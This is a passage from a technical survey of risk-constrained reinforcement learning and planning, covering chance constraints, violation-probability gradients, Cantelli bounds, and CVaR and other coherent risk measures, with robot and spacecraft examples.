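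Ono, Pavone and colleagues (2014) turned this into a general method in *Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration*. They note that earlier versions, from 1970s studies of water management, lacked a theoretical justification. Their method replaces the joint constraint with the union bound and adds a penalty λ for every forbidden step. For a given λ, they solve the problem backward from the last step, as in ordinary dynamic programming. They then adjust λ until the summed risk is just within δ. Because λ is a single number, the search usually takes only 10 to 30 rounds.

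The union bound only slightly overestimated the probability of failure in one test of path planning around obstacles. For limits of 10% and 1%, the computed bounds were 8.70% and 0.95%, and the failure rates in 10,000 simulations were 8.05% and 0.81%. For a limit of 0.1%, the bound was 0.09% and the measured rate was 0.06%, but that rate is based on about six failures.

They also planned a Mars landing on real terrain data, with four million possible positions at each stage. The objective was the distance that the rover would have to drive after landing to visit its scientific targets:

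| Permitted failure probability δ | Computed failure probability | Expected drive |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.990% | 637.8 m |
| 0.1% | 0.016% | 644.8 m |
| 0.01% | 0.0094% | 645.5 m |

On this terrain, making the limit a hundred times stricter adds less than 8 metres of driving. In the middle row, the plan uses only a sixth of the risk it is allowed, which is a weakness of the method. As λ rises, the best landing site switches from one target to another and the failure probability jumps from above 0.1% to far below it, with no value of λ giving a probability in between.

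Schmid and colleagues (2023) close this gap and also remove the union bound. They add the safe-so-far bit to the state and search for the λ at which the policy switches. The agent then chooses at random, once per episode, between the policy just below the switch and the one just above it. They prove that some optimal solution mixes at most two deterministic policies. In the three-step example, the policy with 2.22 fast steps has a violation probability 0.002 below the limit of 0.08. A riskier policy, which also goes fast on the second step after a cost on the first, averages 2.58 fast steps with a violation probability of 0.132. Following the riskier policy in 3.7% of episodes raises the violation probability to exactly 0.08 and the average to 2.23 fast steps. In *Joint Chance Constrained Optimal Control via Linear Programming*, Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2024) obtain an optimal policy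 from a linear program instead of a search over λ.

Some operators will not want a spacecraft to pick its level of risk at random, but requiring a deterministic policy makes the problem much harder. Khonji notes that finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard even with two steps, so no known algorithm solves every large instance in reasonable time. The problem resembles packing a bag with a weight limit. Each state offers a risky action with some reward and some risk, and the planner must choose which to accept while keeping the total risk within δ. Randomizing is like packing a fraction of an item, which makes the problem easy. Khonji gives an algorithm that comes as close to the optimum as desired in reasonable time if few states at any one step share possible futures.

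Cordiano and colleagues extend exact planning to tasks with no end, again by adjusting λ. They state that their method converges to a deterministic policy that is optimal and within the limit. The proof assumes that the failure probability converges as λ does. It does not converge if the policy switches abruptly at the final λ, as it did between the two Martian landing sites, so the guarantee is in doubt in such cases.

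### Choosing δ

None of these methods determines what δ should be. According to Ono and colleagues, operators of the Mars Exploration Rovers decided whether to correct a spacecraft's course before entry by checking whether the probability of a safe landing was above a threshold, which was 91% for Spirit (δ = 0.09) and 96% for Opportunity (δ = 0.04). Both numbers are judgements about how much risk a mission can bear. A planner can help with these judgements only by showing how much a stricter limit would worsen performance, as in the table of driving distances.

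The choice of δ also depends on what counts as an episode. At a δ of 0.001 per delivery, a depot that makes 10,000 deliveries a year would average about ten failures a year. To keep the chance of any failure during the year below 5%, the depot would need a δ of about 0.000005 per delivery.

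## Training a policy under a chance constraint

A learning agent, unlike a planner with a known model, has only the episodes it has tried. To train a policy with parameters θ, it must estimate from them how the violation probability changes with θ.

### The gradient of a violation probability

Let F equal 1 if an episode fails and 0 otherwise, where failure means either exceeding the cost limit ℓ or entering a forbidden state. F jumps between two values, so it has no useful derivative. The violation probability still has a gradient, because changing θ changes how likely each episode is, while the same episodes count as failures as before. An episode τ has probability

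p(τ) = ρ(s₀) × π(a₀ | s₀) P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × …

and the violation probability is the sum of F(τ) p(τ) over all episodes. Since ∇p = p ∇log p, the gradient of that sum is the expectation of F ∇log p. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the starting and transition probabilities drop out, as in the ordinary policy gradient:

∇P(F = 1) = E[ F × Σ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

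The sum on the right is called the episode's score. To estimate the gradient, the agent adds up the scores of its failed episodes and divides by the total number of episodes.

Suppose the delivery robot takes the fast route with probability q = 0.5, 1% of fast trips end in a collision, and slow trips never do. The violation probability is 0.01q, so its derivative with respect to q is 0.01. The score for a fast trip is 1/q = 2, so in a batch of 100 episodes each collision adds 2/100 = 0.02 to the estimate of this derivative. About 61% of batches contain no collision and give an estimate of zero, and the rest give at least twice the true value. Under a stricter δ, a policy that satisfies the constraint has fewer collisions, so even more batches give an estimate of zero.

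*Policy Gradients for Probabilistic Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Subramanian and Paternain, 2022) starts from the probability of staying safe. It uses G = 1 − F, which is 1 only if every state in the episode is safe, and gets the same formula with the opposite sign. Chen and colleagues believed this was the first explicit gradient for such a constraint, although Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues had published a policy-gradient method for chance constraints in 2017. Mestres and colleagues derive the formula directly from a 1990 identity.

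The two versions agree on average because the score has mean zero, but they differ in noise. With G, every safe episode contributes to the estimate and failed episodes do not. In the two-route example, where the true value is 0.01, an estimate from 100 episodes has a standard deviation of 0.014 with F and 0.20 with G. Mestres and colleagues show that subtracting a baseline from the indicator leaves the average unchanged, as long as the baseline depends only on what happened before the action. Subtracting 1 from G gives −F, which removes most of the noise in this example.

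In an ordinary policy gradient, an action gets credit only for the rewards that follow it. Here, every action gets credit for the outcome of the whole episode. A critic can make this credit more specific by predicting the probability of remaining safe after each action. Each action's score is then multiplied by that probability, or by zero if the episode has already failed, so the steps before a failure also contribute to the gradient. Chen and his co-authors prove that these multipliers have lower variance than G, but their proof leaves out the scores, and they describe the lower variance of the gradient itself as an intuition.

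In the two-route example, the critic alone barely helps. It predicts 0.99 for the fast route and 1 for the slow one, so the standard deviation stays at 0.20. Subtracting the average prediction, 0.995, as a baseline removes the noise, because every episode then contributes exactly 0.01. This assumes a perfect critic, but a real one must learn the difference between 0.99 and 1 from the same rare collisions.

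### How much reward the exact constraint can gain

A simpler way to train is to use the union bound and keep E[N], the expected number of unsafe steps, at or below δ, but this can rule out policies that the chance constraint would allow. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, bound the reward this wastes. If an episode has T + 1 states, N is at most T + 1, and so

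E[N] ≤ δ implies P(N ≥ 1) ≤ δ, which implies E[N] ≤ (T + 1)δ

The best reward under the chance constraint therefore lies between the best rewards under the two limits on E[N]. Going from the strict limit to the loose one allows Tδ more unsafe steps on average. The best reward is concave in the budget, so each additional unit is worth at most λ, the optimal multiplier at the strict limit. This assumes that the policy class can represent any policy. It gives

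R(count) ≤ R(chance) ≤ R(count) + λTδ

where R(count) is the best reward under E[N] ≤ δ and R(chance) is the best under the chance constraint. With δ = 0.05 and T = 20, the chance constraint can gain at most the value of one additional expected unsafe step. It gains nothing if the first failure ends the episode, since the union bound is then exact.

Chen and colleagues train with a Lagrange multiplier on the violation probability. A failed episode raises the multiplier by 1 − δ times a step size, and a safe one lowers it by δ times the same step size. At δ = 0.05, one failure offsets nineteen safe episodes. They prove that, averaged over all the policies in a long training run, the probability of safety is at least 1 − δ and the reward is close to the best possible. Any single policy, including the last, can still be unsafe. The proof assumes that the policy nearly maximizes the penalized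 objective before each change of the multiplier, but in their experiments they take only one gradient step.

In the first experiment, an agent had to cross a room and avoid all five obstacles in 95% of episodes. With both versions of the gradient, the share of safe episodes had settled near 95% after 250,000 training episodes. The version with a critic reached that level faster and varied less between runs. The critic was easy to learn because it had only two parameters and computed safety from the distance to the nearest obstacle. In a comparison using fixed penalties, policies trained with the chance constraint generally earned more reward than equally safe policies trained with the limit on unsafe steps.

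The second task was a simulated lunar lander that had to keep its speed below 0.9 throughout the descent, again in 95% of episodes. The third experiment used two tasks from Safety Gym, a standard benchmark in which simulated robots drive to a goal among hazards. The table gives average safety for the lander, and average reward followed by safety for the driving tasks:

| Constraint during training | Lunar lander | PointGoal1 | CarGoal1 |
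|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 14.8; 80.6% | 17.7; 79.9% |
| Expected cost | 89.0% | 5.6; 89.4% | 7.9; 89.4% |
| Chance constraint, no critic | 93.3% | not tested | not tested |
| Chance constraint, with critic | 95.3% | 6.8; 94.3% | 14.6; 99.1% |

On the lander, the version with a critic reached the target and earned almost as much reward as unconstrained training. The driving results are weaker evidence. On PointGoal1, average rewards under the two constraints differ by 1.1, while the standard deviation across runs is about 6. On CarGoal1, safety under the expected-cost constraint has a standard deviation of 30 percentage points over ten runs, which nine almost perfectly safe runs and one completely unsafe run would produce. The expected-cost runs also used a different learning algorithm, so the constraint may not explain the whole difference.

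### Bounding the probability with a mean and a variance

Tangri and Calliess avoid the failure indicator. Their algorithm, which they first released in January 2026 and renamed Canary in a September revision, limits an upper bound on the violation probability that depends only on the mean μ and standard deviation σ of C. Every episode with a nonzero cost helps to estimate these two numbers. (Jung and colleagues avoid the indicator differently, by learning a quantile of C.)

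The bound follows from Markov's inequality. Suppose μ < ℓ, and take any u ≥ 0. If C is at least ℓ, then (C − μ + u)² is at least (ℓ − μ + u)². The expectation of the first square is σ² + u², so

P(C ≥ ℓ) ≤ (σ² + u²) / (ℓ − μ + u)²

The right-hand side is smallest at u = σ²/(ℓ − μ), which gives Cantelli's inequality:

P(C ≥ ℓ) ≤ σ² / (σ² + (ℓ − μ)²)

This bound is at most δ when σ² ≤ δσ² + δ(ℓ − μ)². Dividing by δ and rearranging gives the Cantelli constraint:

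(1/δ − 1) σ² ≤ (ℓ − μ)²

With δ = 0.01, ℓ = 25 and μ = 15, the constraint becomes 99σ² ≤ 100, so σ can be at most about 1. If C were normally distributed, σ could be as high as 4.3 without raising the violation probability above 1%. But no looser rule is safe for every distribution. For example, a cost that is 25 in 1% of episodes and about 14.9 in the rest has a mean of 15 and a σ of 1.005, and it reaches ℓ in exactly 1% of episodes.

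Unlike a chance constraint, the Cantelli constraint depends on how bad the failures are. The delivery robot's fast route, which has a 1% chance of a cost of 150, meets a chance constraint with ℓ = 10 and δ = 0.01. It fails the Cantelli constraint because its variance is about 223, which makes the left-hand side about 22,000, while the right-hand side is only 72. Episodes with unusually low cost also raise the variance, so the Cantelli constraint can reject a policy that never exceeds the limit. For example, a policy with a cost of 20 in 90% of episodes and 0 in the rest never exceeds a limit of 25. It has μ = 18 and σ = 6, and the constraint rejects it at δ = 0.01 because 99 × 36 = 3,564 is more than 7² = 49.

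Since σ² = E[C²] − μ², the algorithm needs the second moment E[C²]. C² depends on the whole episode, but it can be split into charges for individual steps. If the cost so far is y and the next step costs c, the square of the running total grows by

(y + c)² − y² = c² + 2yc

Summing c² + 2yc over all steps therefore gives C². For an episode with costs of 1, 0 and 2, the terms are 1, 0 and 4 + 4 = 8, which sum to 9, or 3². The state must include y or, equivalently, the remaining limit ℓ − y. A second cost critic can then predict E[C²] like any other expected cost.

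Canary uses these estimates in the trust-region update of Constrained Policy Optimization. It maximizes the estimated reward subject to μ ≤ ℓ and the Cantelli constraint. If no nearby policy has an estimated mean within ℓ, it minimizes that mean. If the limit on the mean can be met but the Cantelli constraint cannot, it reduces the violation of the Cantelli constraint. Tangri and Calliess bound how much an ordinary update can violate the two constraints, assuming exact advantages. As in Constrained Policy Optimization, the bound contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)². Their experiments do not discount costs, so γ is 1 and the bound is infinite.

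They tested Canary on three tasks with δ = 0.02 and 30 training runs each. EcoAnt is a four-legged robot that runs on a limited battery, PointGoal is another navigation task among hazards, and IcyLake is a small grid in which each icy tile costs 1. The table gives the violation probability and then the reward, both averaged over the second half of training:

| Training method | EcoAnt | PointGoal | IcyLake |
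|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 69.4%; 1,321 | 51.2%; 69.0 | 30.8%; 1.00 |
| Failure indicator | 3.0%; 203 | 6.0%; 12.1 | 4.1%; 0.96 |
| Conditional value-at-risk (safer of two methods) | 3.8%; 123 | 1.5%; 6.4 | 2.0%; 0.93 |
| Canary | 0.2%; 81 | 1.1%; 4.0 | 1.6%; 0.67 |

Canary met the 2% limit in every EcoAnt run and in 87% of runs on each of the other tasks. The indicator method met it in 7% of runs on IcyLake and in none on the other tasks. But Canary earned only 40% of the indicator method's reward on EcoAnt, where it used a tenth of the permitted risk. On PointGoal, the conditional value-at-risk method met the limit as often as Canary and earned a reward of 6.4, compared with Canary's 4.0.

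On two of the tasks, EcoAnt and PointGoal, all 60 runs settled outside the Cantelli constraint but were still safe. At δ = 0.02, the constraint requires ℓ to be 7 standard deviations above the mean, and the median distance was 6.1 on EcoAnt and 5.0 on PointGoal. For these distances, Cantelli's inequality guarantees only that the violation probabilities are at most 2.6% and 3.8%. The measured rates were lower because the cost distributions were less extreme than the worst case. Assuming a normal distribution would have caused a much larger error in the other direction, understating the violation probability on EcoAnt by a factor of about two million.

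### Controlling every update

A robot that learns in the real world can do damage at any point in training, so a guarantee about the average policy is of limited use. Mestres and colleagues try to keep every policy in the run within the limit. Let V(θ) be the violation probability minus δ, which is positive when the policy breaks the constraint. Their method, robust safe gradient flow, chooses the direction ξ closest to the reward gradient that satisfies

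νV(θ) + ∇V(θ)·ξ + (β/2)‖ξ‖² ≤ 0

and then moves θ by hξ, where h is the step size and ν and β are positive constants. If the policy is well within the limit, V is negative and the update may increase the risk somewhat. The permitted increase shrinks to zero as the policy approaches the limit. Beyond the limit, the update must reduce the risk.

The quadratic term allows for curvature. If L bounds how fast the gradient of V can change, one step changes V by at most h∇V·ξ + (L/2)h²‖ξ‖². Combining this with the condition on ξ gives, for any step size below both β/L and 1/ν,

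V(θ + hξ) ≤ (1 − νh) V(θ)

A policy that starts safe therefore stays safe. If it starts unsafe, each update reduces its excess risk to at most 1 − νh times its previous value.

When estimates replace exact values, the guarantee holds only up to a margin and with a stated probability. The margin grows with the estimates' bias and sampling error. Running enough episodes per update can make the sampling error as small as desired, but the bias remains. A designer who knows the margin can tighten the constraint by that amount. The proof also requires that at least one permitted direction exist at every update.

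The experiments used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method that discourages large changes to the policy. The algorithm computes a normal PPO update and keeps it if it satisfies the condition above. Otherwise, it uses the closest update that does.

Mestres and colleagues trained a Unitree G1 humanoid robot in simulation to walk, squat and crawl, using 10-second episodes and δ = 0.1. While walking, the robot had to keep its base at least 0.67 metres high, limit its tilt and stay balanced over its feet. While squatting, it had to keep its base above 0.4 metres, and while crawling, it had to keep its base and head below 0.2 metres. They also trained a small Crazyflie drone, with δ = 0.05, to fly between changing targets while staying at least 0.1 metres from obstacles and the edge of the arena. Each training run took 520 to 790 million simulated steps.

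Averaged over five runs, the method had fewer violations than plain PPO on every humanoid task. On the squat, it was safer than both Constrained Policy Optimization, which earned less reward, and a Lagrange-multiplier version of PPO, which earned a similar reward. PPO with a well-chosen penalty did about as well, but the right penalty differed from task to task. On the drone task, PPO with penalties earned more reward than the method but violated the constraint more often, and raising the penalties made training unstable. The humanoid and drone policies ran on the real machines without further training. The paper describes successful hardware runs but gives no failure rates for them.

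In these experiments, Mestres and colleagues trained on a substitute for the chance constraint. They found that the 0/1 indicator tended to stall learning, possibly because it is so sparse, so they replaced it with a cost of nearly 1 for each unsafe step and a small credit for each safe step. The credit grows with the distance from danger. Without discounting, keeping the expected total at or below zero guarantees a violation probability of at most δ. They used a discount factor of 0.99, which worked better in practice but weakens the guarantee. For the humanoid's 500-step episodes and δ = 0.1, their formula gives an upper bound of about 3 on the violation probability, which has no effect because a probability cannot exceed 1.

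They acknowledge that the experiments do not meet the theory's conditions on step size and number of episodes, that they have no tight estimate of the biases, and that the guarantees are loose. For the squatting policy, which has at least 164,000 parameters and went through about 6,000 updates, guaranteeing a margin of about 0.026 throughout the run with 94% confidence would take roughly 8 trillion episodes per update. The experiment ran 4,096 simulated robots in parallel, for 24 steps each. The 8 trillion figure is a rough calculation that uses the constants from training and assumes that the estimates are unbiased and that each component of the estimated gradient lies between −1 and 1.

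### Comparing the guarantees

| Method | What the theory guarantees | Main assumptions | What the experiments did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Safety of at least 1 − δ, averaged over the policies in a long run | Each update nearly solves the penalized problem, and some policy is safe with room to spare | One gradient step per update |
| Tangri and Calliess | A bound on how far one ordinary update can break the mean and Cantelli constraints | Exact advantages, bounded and discounted costs | Estimated advantages and undiscounted costs |
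| Mestres and colleagues | Excess risk within a margin after every update, with a stated probability | Enough episodes, small steps, bounded bias, and a permitted direction at every update | Far fewer episodes, and a discounted cost in place of the indicator |

The guarantee of Mestres and colleagues is the most relevant to learning on a physical robot, because it covers the whole training run and accounts for sampling error. If training takes place in a simulator, only the final policy needs to be safe. None of the guarantees covers the final policies in these experiments, so the evidence for their safety is the measured violation rates.

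## Conditional value-at-risk and other coherent risk measures

A limit on conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) depends on how high the costs are in bad episodes, unlike a chance constraint. CVaR, which some financial writers call expected shortfall, is the average cost over the worst fraction α of episodes, so at α = 0.05 it is the average over the worst 5%. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2000) developed it for investment portfolios in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*.

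### The average of the worst episodes

The definition needs care when many episodes have the same cost, because the edge of the worst 5% may then fall inside a group of equal costs. On the delivery robot's fast route, 1% of episodes cost 150 and the rest cost 0. The worst 5% therefore consists of all the collisions and enough free episodes to make up the other 4%:

CVaR(C) = (0.01 × 150 + 0.04 × 0) / 0.05 = 30

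At α = 0.01, the tail contains only collisions and the CVaR is 150.

Two common shortcuts for computing CVaR give different answers here. The value-at-risk (VaR) at α = 0.05 is 0, so averaging all episodes that cost at least the VaR includes every episode and gives 1.5, while averaging only those that cost more than the VaR gives 150. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002) prove in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* that CVaR lies between these two averages when both exist. All three are equal if no single cost has positive probability, as with a normal distribution. Otherwise, the correct calculation includes only as many of the episodes whose cost equals the VaR as are needed to fill the worst fraction α. For the can-collecting robot that always searches, the worst 5% of shifts consists of the 0.4% with four rescues and another 4.6% with three, so the CVaR is 3.08 rescues.

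The same rule applies to samples. In a batch of 30 episodes, the worst 5% is 1.5 episodes, so the estimate gives the highest-cost episode full weight and the next one half weight. Acerbi and Tasche (2001) show in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* that the average of the worst share of a sample converges to the CVaR as the sample grows, even when the sample quantile does not converge.

CVaR also changes continuously with α. For the fast route, it is 1.5/α for α ≥ 0.01 and 150 for smaller α, whereas VaR jumps from 0 to 150 at α = 0.01. CVaR equals the mean cost at α = 1 and approaches the highest possible cost as α shrinks toward zero.

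### CVaR as a minimum

Rockafellar and Uryasev's second form of CVaR needs no sorting of episodes:

CVaR(C) = min over ν of { ν + E[(C − ν)⁺] / α }

Here ν is a trial threshold, and (C − ν)⁺ is the excess of C over ν, or zero if there is none.

To find the minimum, raise ν slightly. The first term grows by the same amount, and the expected excess falls by that amount times P(C > ν). The slope of the whole expression is therefore

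1 − P(C > ν)/α

The slope is negative while more than a fraction α of episodes have a cost above ν, and zero or positive after that. The minimum is therefore at the smallest ν with P(C > ν) ≤ α, which is the VaR.

At that point, the expression equals the average cost of the tail, which is the worst fraction α of episodes. Every episode in the tail has a cost of at least the VaR, and no other episode has a higher cost than that, so the expected excess over the VaR comes entirely from the tail. Dividing this excess by α gives the tail's average excess, and adding the VaR gives its average cost.

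For the fast route at α = 0.05 and ν between 0 and 150, the expression is

ν + 0.01 × (150 − ν)/0.05 = 30 + 0.8ν

and its minimum is 30, at ν = 0. At α = 0.01, it equals 150 for every ν in that range.

This form is useful in training because it contains only an expectation. CVaR is at most ℓ exactly when some ν makes the expression at most ℓ, so an algorithm can search for the policy and ν together. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2017) rewrites its CVaR-constrained problem this way.

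### CVaR as a worst case

The third form concerns doubts about the probabilities themselves. Suppose an adversary may multiply the probability of each outcome by a weight Q, as long as no weight exceeds 1/α and the new probabilities still add up to one. CVaR is the highest mean cost that the adversary can produce:

CVaR(C) = max E[QC], subject to 0 ≤ Q ≤ 1/α and E[Q] = 1

The adversary maximizes the mean by giving the costliest outcomes the full weight 1/α until the new probabilities sum to one. These outcomes had a total original probability of α, so they are the worst fraction α of episodes, and the new mean is their average cost. At α = 0.05, the adversary can make a collision on the fast route 20 times as likely, raising its probability from 1% to 20% and the mean to 0.2 × 150 = 30. At α = 0.01, a collision becomes certain and the mean is 150.

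*On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (Godbout and Durand, 2025) describes 1/α as a perturbation budget. A CVaR computed in a simulator at α = 0.05 is an upper bound on the mean cost in reality, provided that no outcome is more than 20 times as likely in reality as in the simulator. The bound gives no protection against an accident that never happens in the simulator, because the condition then requires the accident's real probability to be zero too.

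### What a CVaR limit guarantees

Suppose a policy satisfies CVaR(C) ≤ ℓ. Every cost in the tail is at least the VaR, so the tail average is too, and

VaR(C) ≤ CVaR(C) ≤ ℓ

The limit CVaR(C) ≤ ℓ implies both the chance constraint P(C > ℓ) ≤ δ with δ = α and the same limit on the mean, E[C] ≤ ℓ. The chance constraint follows because CVaR is at least as large as VaR, and VaR(C) ≤ ℓ is equivalent to P(C > ℓ) ≤ α. The limit on the mean follows because CVaR is the highest mean cost the adversary can produce, and the adversary could leave every probability unchanged (Q = 1).

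A policy can satisfy the chance constraint and still violate the CVaR constraint. With ℓ = 10 and α = 0.05, the fast route has a violation probability of 1% and a mean cost of 1.5, but its CVaR is 30, three times the limit. The slow route always has a cost of 2, so its CVaR is also 2. A robot that mixes the two can take the fast route in up to 27% of its episodes, at which point its CVaR reaches the limit of 10 and its violation probability is 0.27%. If a designer only wants the violation probability to be at most 5%, the CVaR limit is far stricter than necessary.

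### The four axioms

Why average the tail, when there are many other ways to turn a random cost into a single number? Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a reasonable measure should have, and called a measure with all of them coherent. For costs X and Y, and a risk measure R, the axioms are:

| Axiom | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Monotonicity | If X is never higher than Y, its risk is not higher either |
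| Translation invariance | Adding a certain cost of 5 adds 5 to the risk |
| Positive homogeneity | Doubling every cost doubles the risk |
| Subadditivity | R(X + Y) ≤ R(X) + R(Y): the risk of two costs together is at most the sum of their separate risks |

VaR satisfies the first three but not subadditivity. Suppose a robot faces two independent hazards, each with a 4% probability of incurring a cost of 100. At α = 0.05, each hazard alone has a VaR of 0, because 4% is less than 5%. The probability that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.96² = 7.84%, which is more than 5%, so the VaR of the total cost is 100, a risk that checking the VaR of each hazard separately would miss.

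The CVaR of each hazard is 0.04 × 100/0.05 = 80. Both occur with probability 0.16%, so the worst 5% of episodes consists of 0.16% with a cost of 200 and 4.84% with a cost of 100:

CVaR(X + Y) = (0.0016 × 200 + 0.0484 × 100)/0.05 = 103.2

This is well below the sum of 160. The worst-case form explains why the CVaR of the total can never exceed the sum of the separate CVaRs. The adversary can choose different weights for X and Y when the costs are separate, but must use the same weights for both in the total. Rockafellar (2007), in *Coherent Approaches to Risk in Optimization Under Uncertainty*, gives the general result: apart from a technical continuity condition, a measure is coherent exactly when it is the worst mean over some set of reweightings. The plain mean and the highest possible cost are therefore coherent too.

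Subadditivity lets a designer divide a CVaR limit among subsystems. If the CVaR of cost is at most 4 for a robot's arm and at most 6 for its wheels, then the CVaR of their total cost is at most 10 at the same α. A designer can also divide a chance constraint, but must divide δ as well as the cost limit. In the two-hazard example, each hazard's cost exceeds zero with probability 4%, so by the union bound the total exceeds zero with probability at most 8%.

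In finance, subadditivity also means that spreading money over several investments never raises the risk above the average of their separate risks, but this guarantee doesn't extend to a robot that chooses between policies at random. Suppose one policy always costs 10 and another costs 50 in 1% of episodes and nothing otherwise. Both have a CVaR of 10 at α = 0.05. If the robot flips a coin before each episode to choose between them, the worst 5% consists of 0.5% at a cost of 50 and 4.5% at a cost of 10, so the CVaR is 14. The robot incurs the full cost of whichever policy it picks, whereas an investor who holds half of each asset bears half of each loss. Rockafellar and Uryasev say that their convexity results require that the decision not affect the probabilities, which a policy does. Violation probabilities don't have this problem, because a coin flip between two policies gives exactly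 the average of their violation probabilities.

### Other measures of the tail

CVaR gives equal weight to everything inside the tail and none to anything outside it. A spectral risk measure lets the weight vary. Writing VaR_u for the value-at-risk with tail fraction u, it is

∫₀¹ w(u) VaR_u(C) du

where the weights w are never negative, integrate to one, and never fall as the costs get worse. CVaR is the case with w = 1/α inside the tail and 0 outside. Acerbi's *Spectral measures of risk* gives the conditions on the weights under which such a measure is coherent, and an average of several CVaRs with different α always satisfies them. A designer can therefore combine, say, the worst 5% of episodes with the worst 0.01%.

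*Spectral-Risk Safe Reinforcement Learning with Convergence Guarantees* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2024) uses spectral measures as constraints. In one example, the weights rise smoothly as a power of the quantile level. At the 95% setting, w(u) = 20(1 − u)¹⁹, and the measure equals the expected cost of the worst of 20 independent episodes. For the fast route, this expected cost is 27.3, close to the CVaR of 30.

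Entropic risk penalizes high costs exponentially:

λ log E[exp(C/λ)]

The parameter λ > 0 has the same units as the cost, and a smaller λ means greater risk aversion. Entropic risk is smooth and depends on the whole distribution, but it is not coherent because it lacks positive homogeneity. With λ = 50, the fast route has an entropic risk of 8.7. Doubling every cost raises it to 80.7, more than nine times as high. This also breaks subadditivity, since the doubled cost is the original cost added to itself. Chow and colleagues note that the parameter is often difficult to choose.

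Entropic value-at-risk replaces λ with a tail fraction. Applying Markov's inequality to exp(C/λ) gives

P(C ≥ ℓ) ≤ E[exp(C/λ)] / exp(ℓ/λ)

The right-hand side equals α when ℓ = λ log(E[exp(C/λ)]/α), and entropic value-at-risk is the smallest value of this expression over all λ. It is coherent, and a limit on it again implies the chance constraint with δ = α. In the worst-case form, the adversary must keep the average of Q log Q at or below log(1/α), instead of obeying a cap on each weight. Any weights that satisfy CVaR's cap also satisfy this limit, so entropic value-at-risk is never lower than CVaR. The adversary can also put much more weight on very rare outcomes. At α = 0.05, it can raise the probability of a collision on the fast route from 1% to 77%, compared with 20% under CVaR.

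Optimized certainty equivalents generalize the minimum formula. They replace the excess (C − ν)⁺/α with another convex, increasing penalty g(C − ν), where g is zero at zero and has a slope of one there (or a kink whose slopes lie on either side of one):

min over ν of { ν + E[g(C − ν)] }

One can think of ν as a part of the cost that the agent accepts as certain, and of g as the penalty on the rest. CVaR uses g(x) = x⁺/α, and entropic risk uses g(x) = λ(exp(x/λ) − 1). *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Mortensen and Talebi, 2026) also lists mean-variance as a member of this family. Some members, such as entropic risk, are not coherent. If g consists of two straight lines that meet at zero, the measure is coherent, but it is only a weighted average of the mean and a CVaR.

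The main benefit of the family is that one algorithm can handle all its members, because the problem is an ordinary expectation once ν is fixed. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues, 2025) uses this to train agents with existing methods, but applies the measure to rewards at individual steps rather than to the total for an episode.

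### A catastrophe too rare to matter

Suppose a policy costs nothing in nearly every episode but causes a catastrophe costing 1,000 with probability 0.0001. At α = 0.05, its CVaR is only 0.0001 × 1,000/0.05 = 2, as low as that of the slow route. The catastrophe makes up one part in 500 of the tail, and the other 499 parts dilute it. The measures differ widely in this case:

| Measure | Fast route | Rare catastrophe | Coherent |
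|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.5 | 0.1 | yes |
| VaR, α = 0.05 | 0 | 0 | no |
| CVaR, α = 0.05 | 30 | 2 | yes |
| Spectral: 90% CVaR at α = 0.05, 10% at α = 0.0001 | 42 | 102 | yes |
| Entropic risk, λ = 50 | 8.7 | 539 | no |
| Entropic value-at-risk, α = 0.05 | 115 | 398 | yes |
| Highest possible cost | 150 | 1,000 | yes |

The mean, VaR and CVaR rank the fast route as at least as risky as the catastrophe, while the other four measures rank the catastrophe as riskier.

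An event with cost K and a probability p below α contributes pK/α to the CVaR if the rest of the tail has zero cost. For such events, a CVaR limit of ℓ has the same effect as an expected-cost budget of αℓ. With ℓ = 10 and α = 0.05, that budget is 0.5, so the limit permits a catastrophe with K = 1,000 in one episode out of 2,000. A depot with 10,000 deliveries a year could average five catastrophes a year under this limit. The chance constraint with the same ℓ and α would permit 500.

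Dilution can also reverse the ranking of two policies. Suppose the worst 5% of episodes each have a cost of 9 under a first policy. Under a second policy they each have a cost of 6, except for a catastrophe with a cost of 1,000 in 0.01% of all episodes. The CVaR is 9 for the first policy and about 8 for the second, so an agent that minimizes CVaR would choose the second, accepting the risk of catastrophe in exchange for slightly lower costs in the other bad episodes. This trade may be sensible if 1,000 accurately reflects the severity of the catastrophe, but the purpose of a tail measure was to rule out disasters that an average would tolerate.

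A smaller α reduces the dilution. At α = 0.0001, the tail contains only the catastrophe and the CVaR is 1,000, but an agent would then need about 10,000 episodes to see one from the tail. The exponential measures are sensitive to the catastrophe without a smaller α, but estimating them takes just as much data, because the estimate of every measure in the table is zero if the sample contains no catastrophe.

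### Do axioms from finance suit physical safety?

Rockafellar argues for using coherent measures well beyond finance, including for costs such as pollution and safety hazards. He calls it "generally ridiculous" to constrain only the expectation when the constraint represents a structure's safety. Monotonicity is hard to dispute in any field, since a policy that never costs more than another should not count as riskier. Whether the other axioms are appropriate depends more on what the cost measures.

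Positive homogeneity is the most doubtful axiom. If a robot hits a person twice as hard, the injury may be far more than twice as bad. Rockafellar acknowledges that others have questioned this axiom and offers a broader definition of coherence that omits it and so includes entropic risk. One reply is that the cost should measure the injury, not the force. Positive homogeneity then requires only that a change of units, such as from euros to cents, should not change which policy is best. That is a good defence if someone can put a convincing number on injuries, but in many applications nobody can.

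Another problem with subadditivity is that hazards can interact. Oil on the floor and a heavy load may each be harmless, but together they may prevent a robot from braking in time. This doesn't contradict the axiom, which concerns the sum of two given costs, because the crash is an additional cost that neither hazard has by itself. But an engineer who assessed the hazards separately and added their CVaRs would underestimate the danger. Banks have a similar problem when a merger creates a new way for losses to spread between them.

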